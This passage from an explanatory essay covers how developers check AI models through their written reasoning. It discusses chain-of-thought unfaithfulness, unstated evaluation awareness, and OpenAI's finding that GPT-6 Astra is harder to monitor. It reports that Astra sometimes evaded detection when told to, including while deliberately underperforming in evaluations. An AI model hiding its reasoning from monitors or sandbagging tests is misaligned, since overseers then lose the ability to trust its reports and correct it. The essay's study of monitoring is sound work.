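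The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their sabotage or made aware of tests, so Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the procedure would catch a model that sabotages openly.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. If the assistant wrote "this jar is two years old, so it should go" before answering the question about honey, the company would learn which rule it had used without finding a second case. But this works only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, and Anthropic reported in April 2025 that reasoning models' chains of thought don't always accurately describe how the models reached their answers.

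Later work found that the problem varies with the situation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies (2026)* tested 15 models with cues about which answer somebody preferred. Kimi K2.6 openly committed to the preference in its reasoning about 21 percentage points more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came through a tool. For GLM 5.2, the difference was about 7 points. A developer who had checked a model's reasoning in conversation could therefore trust it too much when the model uses tools.

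Li and colleagues note that a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so stated awareness is only a lower bound on actual awareness. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and that it did not always state either. Probing or intervening on a model's network can sometimes detect what the text leaves out, but outside researchers usually lack the necessary access to leading models.

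OpenAI also tests its models for *monitorability*, which it measures by how much incriminating information a model's reasoning contains when the model misbehaves. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, the system card calls the decrease "substantial". Gizmodo adds that several OpenAI researchers had signed a 2025 paper describing this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

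When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, including when it deliberately underperformed in evaluations. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as describing a decrease in monitorability on the standard evaluations too, which included conditions where nobody tried to change what the monitors could see.

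One reported cause is a change in design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a process in which part of the model's reasoning isn't in natural language. The report came from The Information, a technology publication, and OpenAI's chief scientist and several colleagues criticised it for causing undue alarm.

A decrease in monitorability makes clean reasoning weaker evidence. Suppose that a model following a proxy would reveal this in its reasoning 80 per cent of the time, and that one following the intended concept never would. Starting from 50 per cent each, a transcript with nothing suspicious in it raises the intended concept to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83 per cent. If the first model would reveal the proxy only 20 per cent of the time, the same clean transcript raises it to just 56 per cent. (These rates are invented, as OpenAI's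 tests measure something more complicated.)

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A real improvement may well be the main reason. But if the flags depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, some of the drop could have come from Astra revealing less there. OpenAI concluded from the results that auditing techniques need to go beyond the chain of thought.
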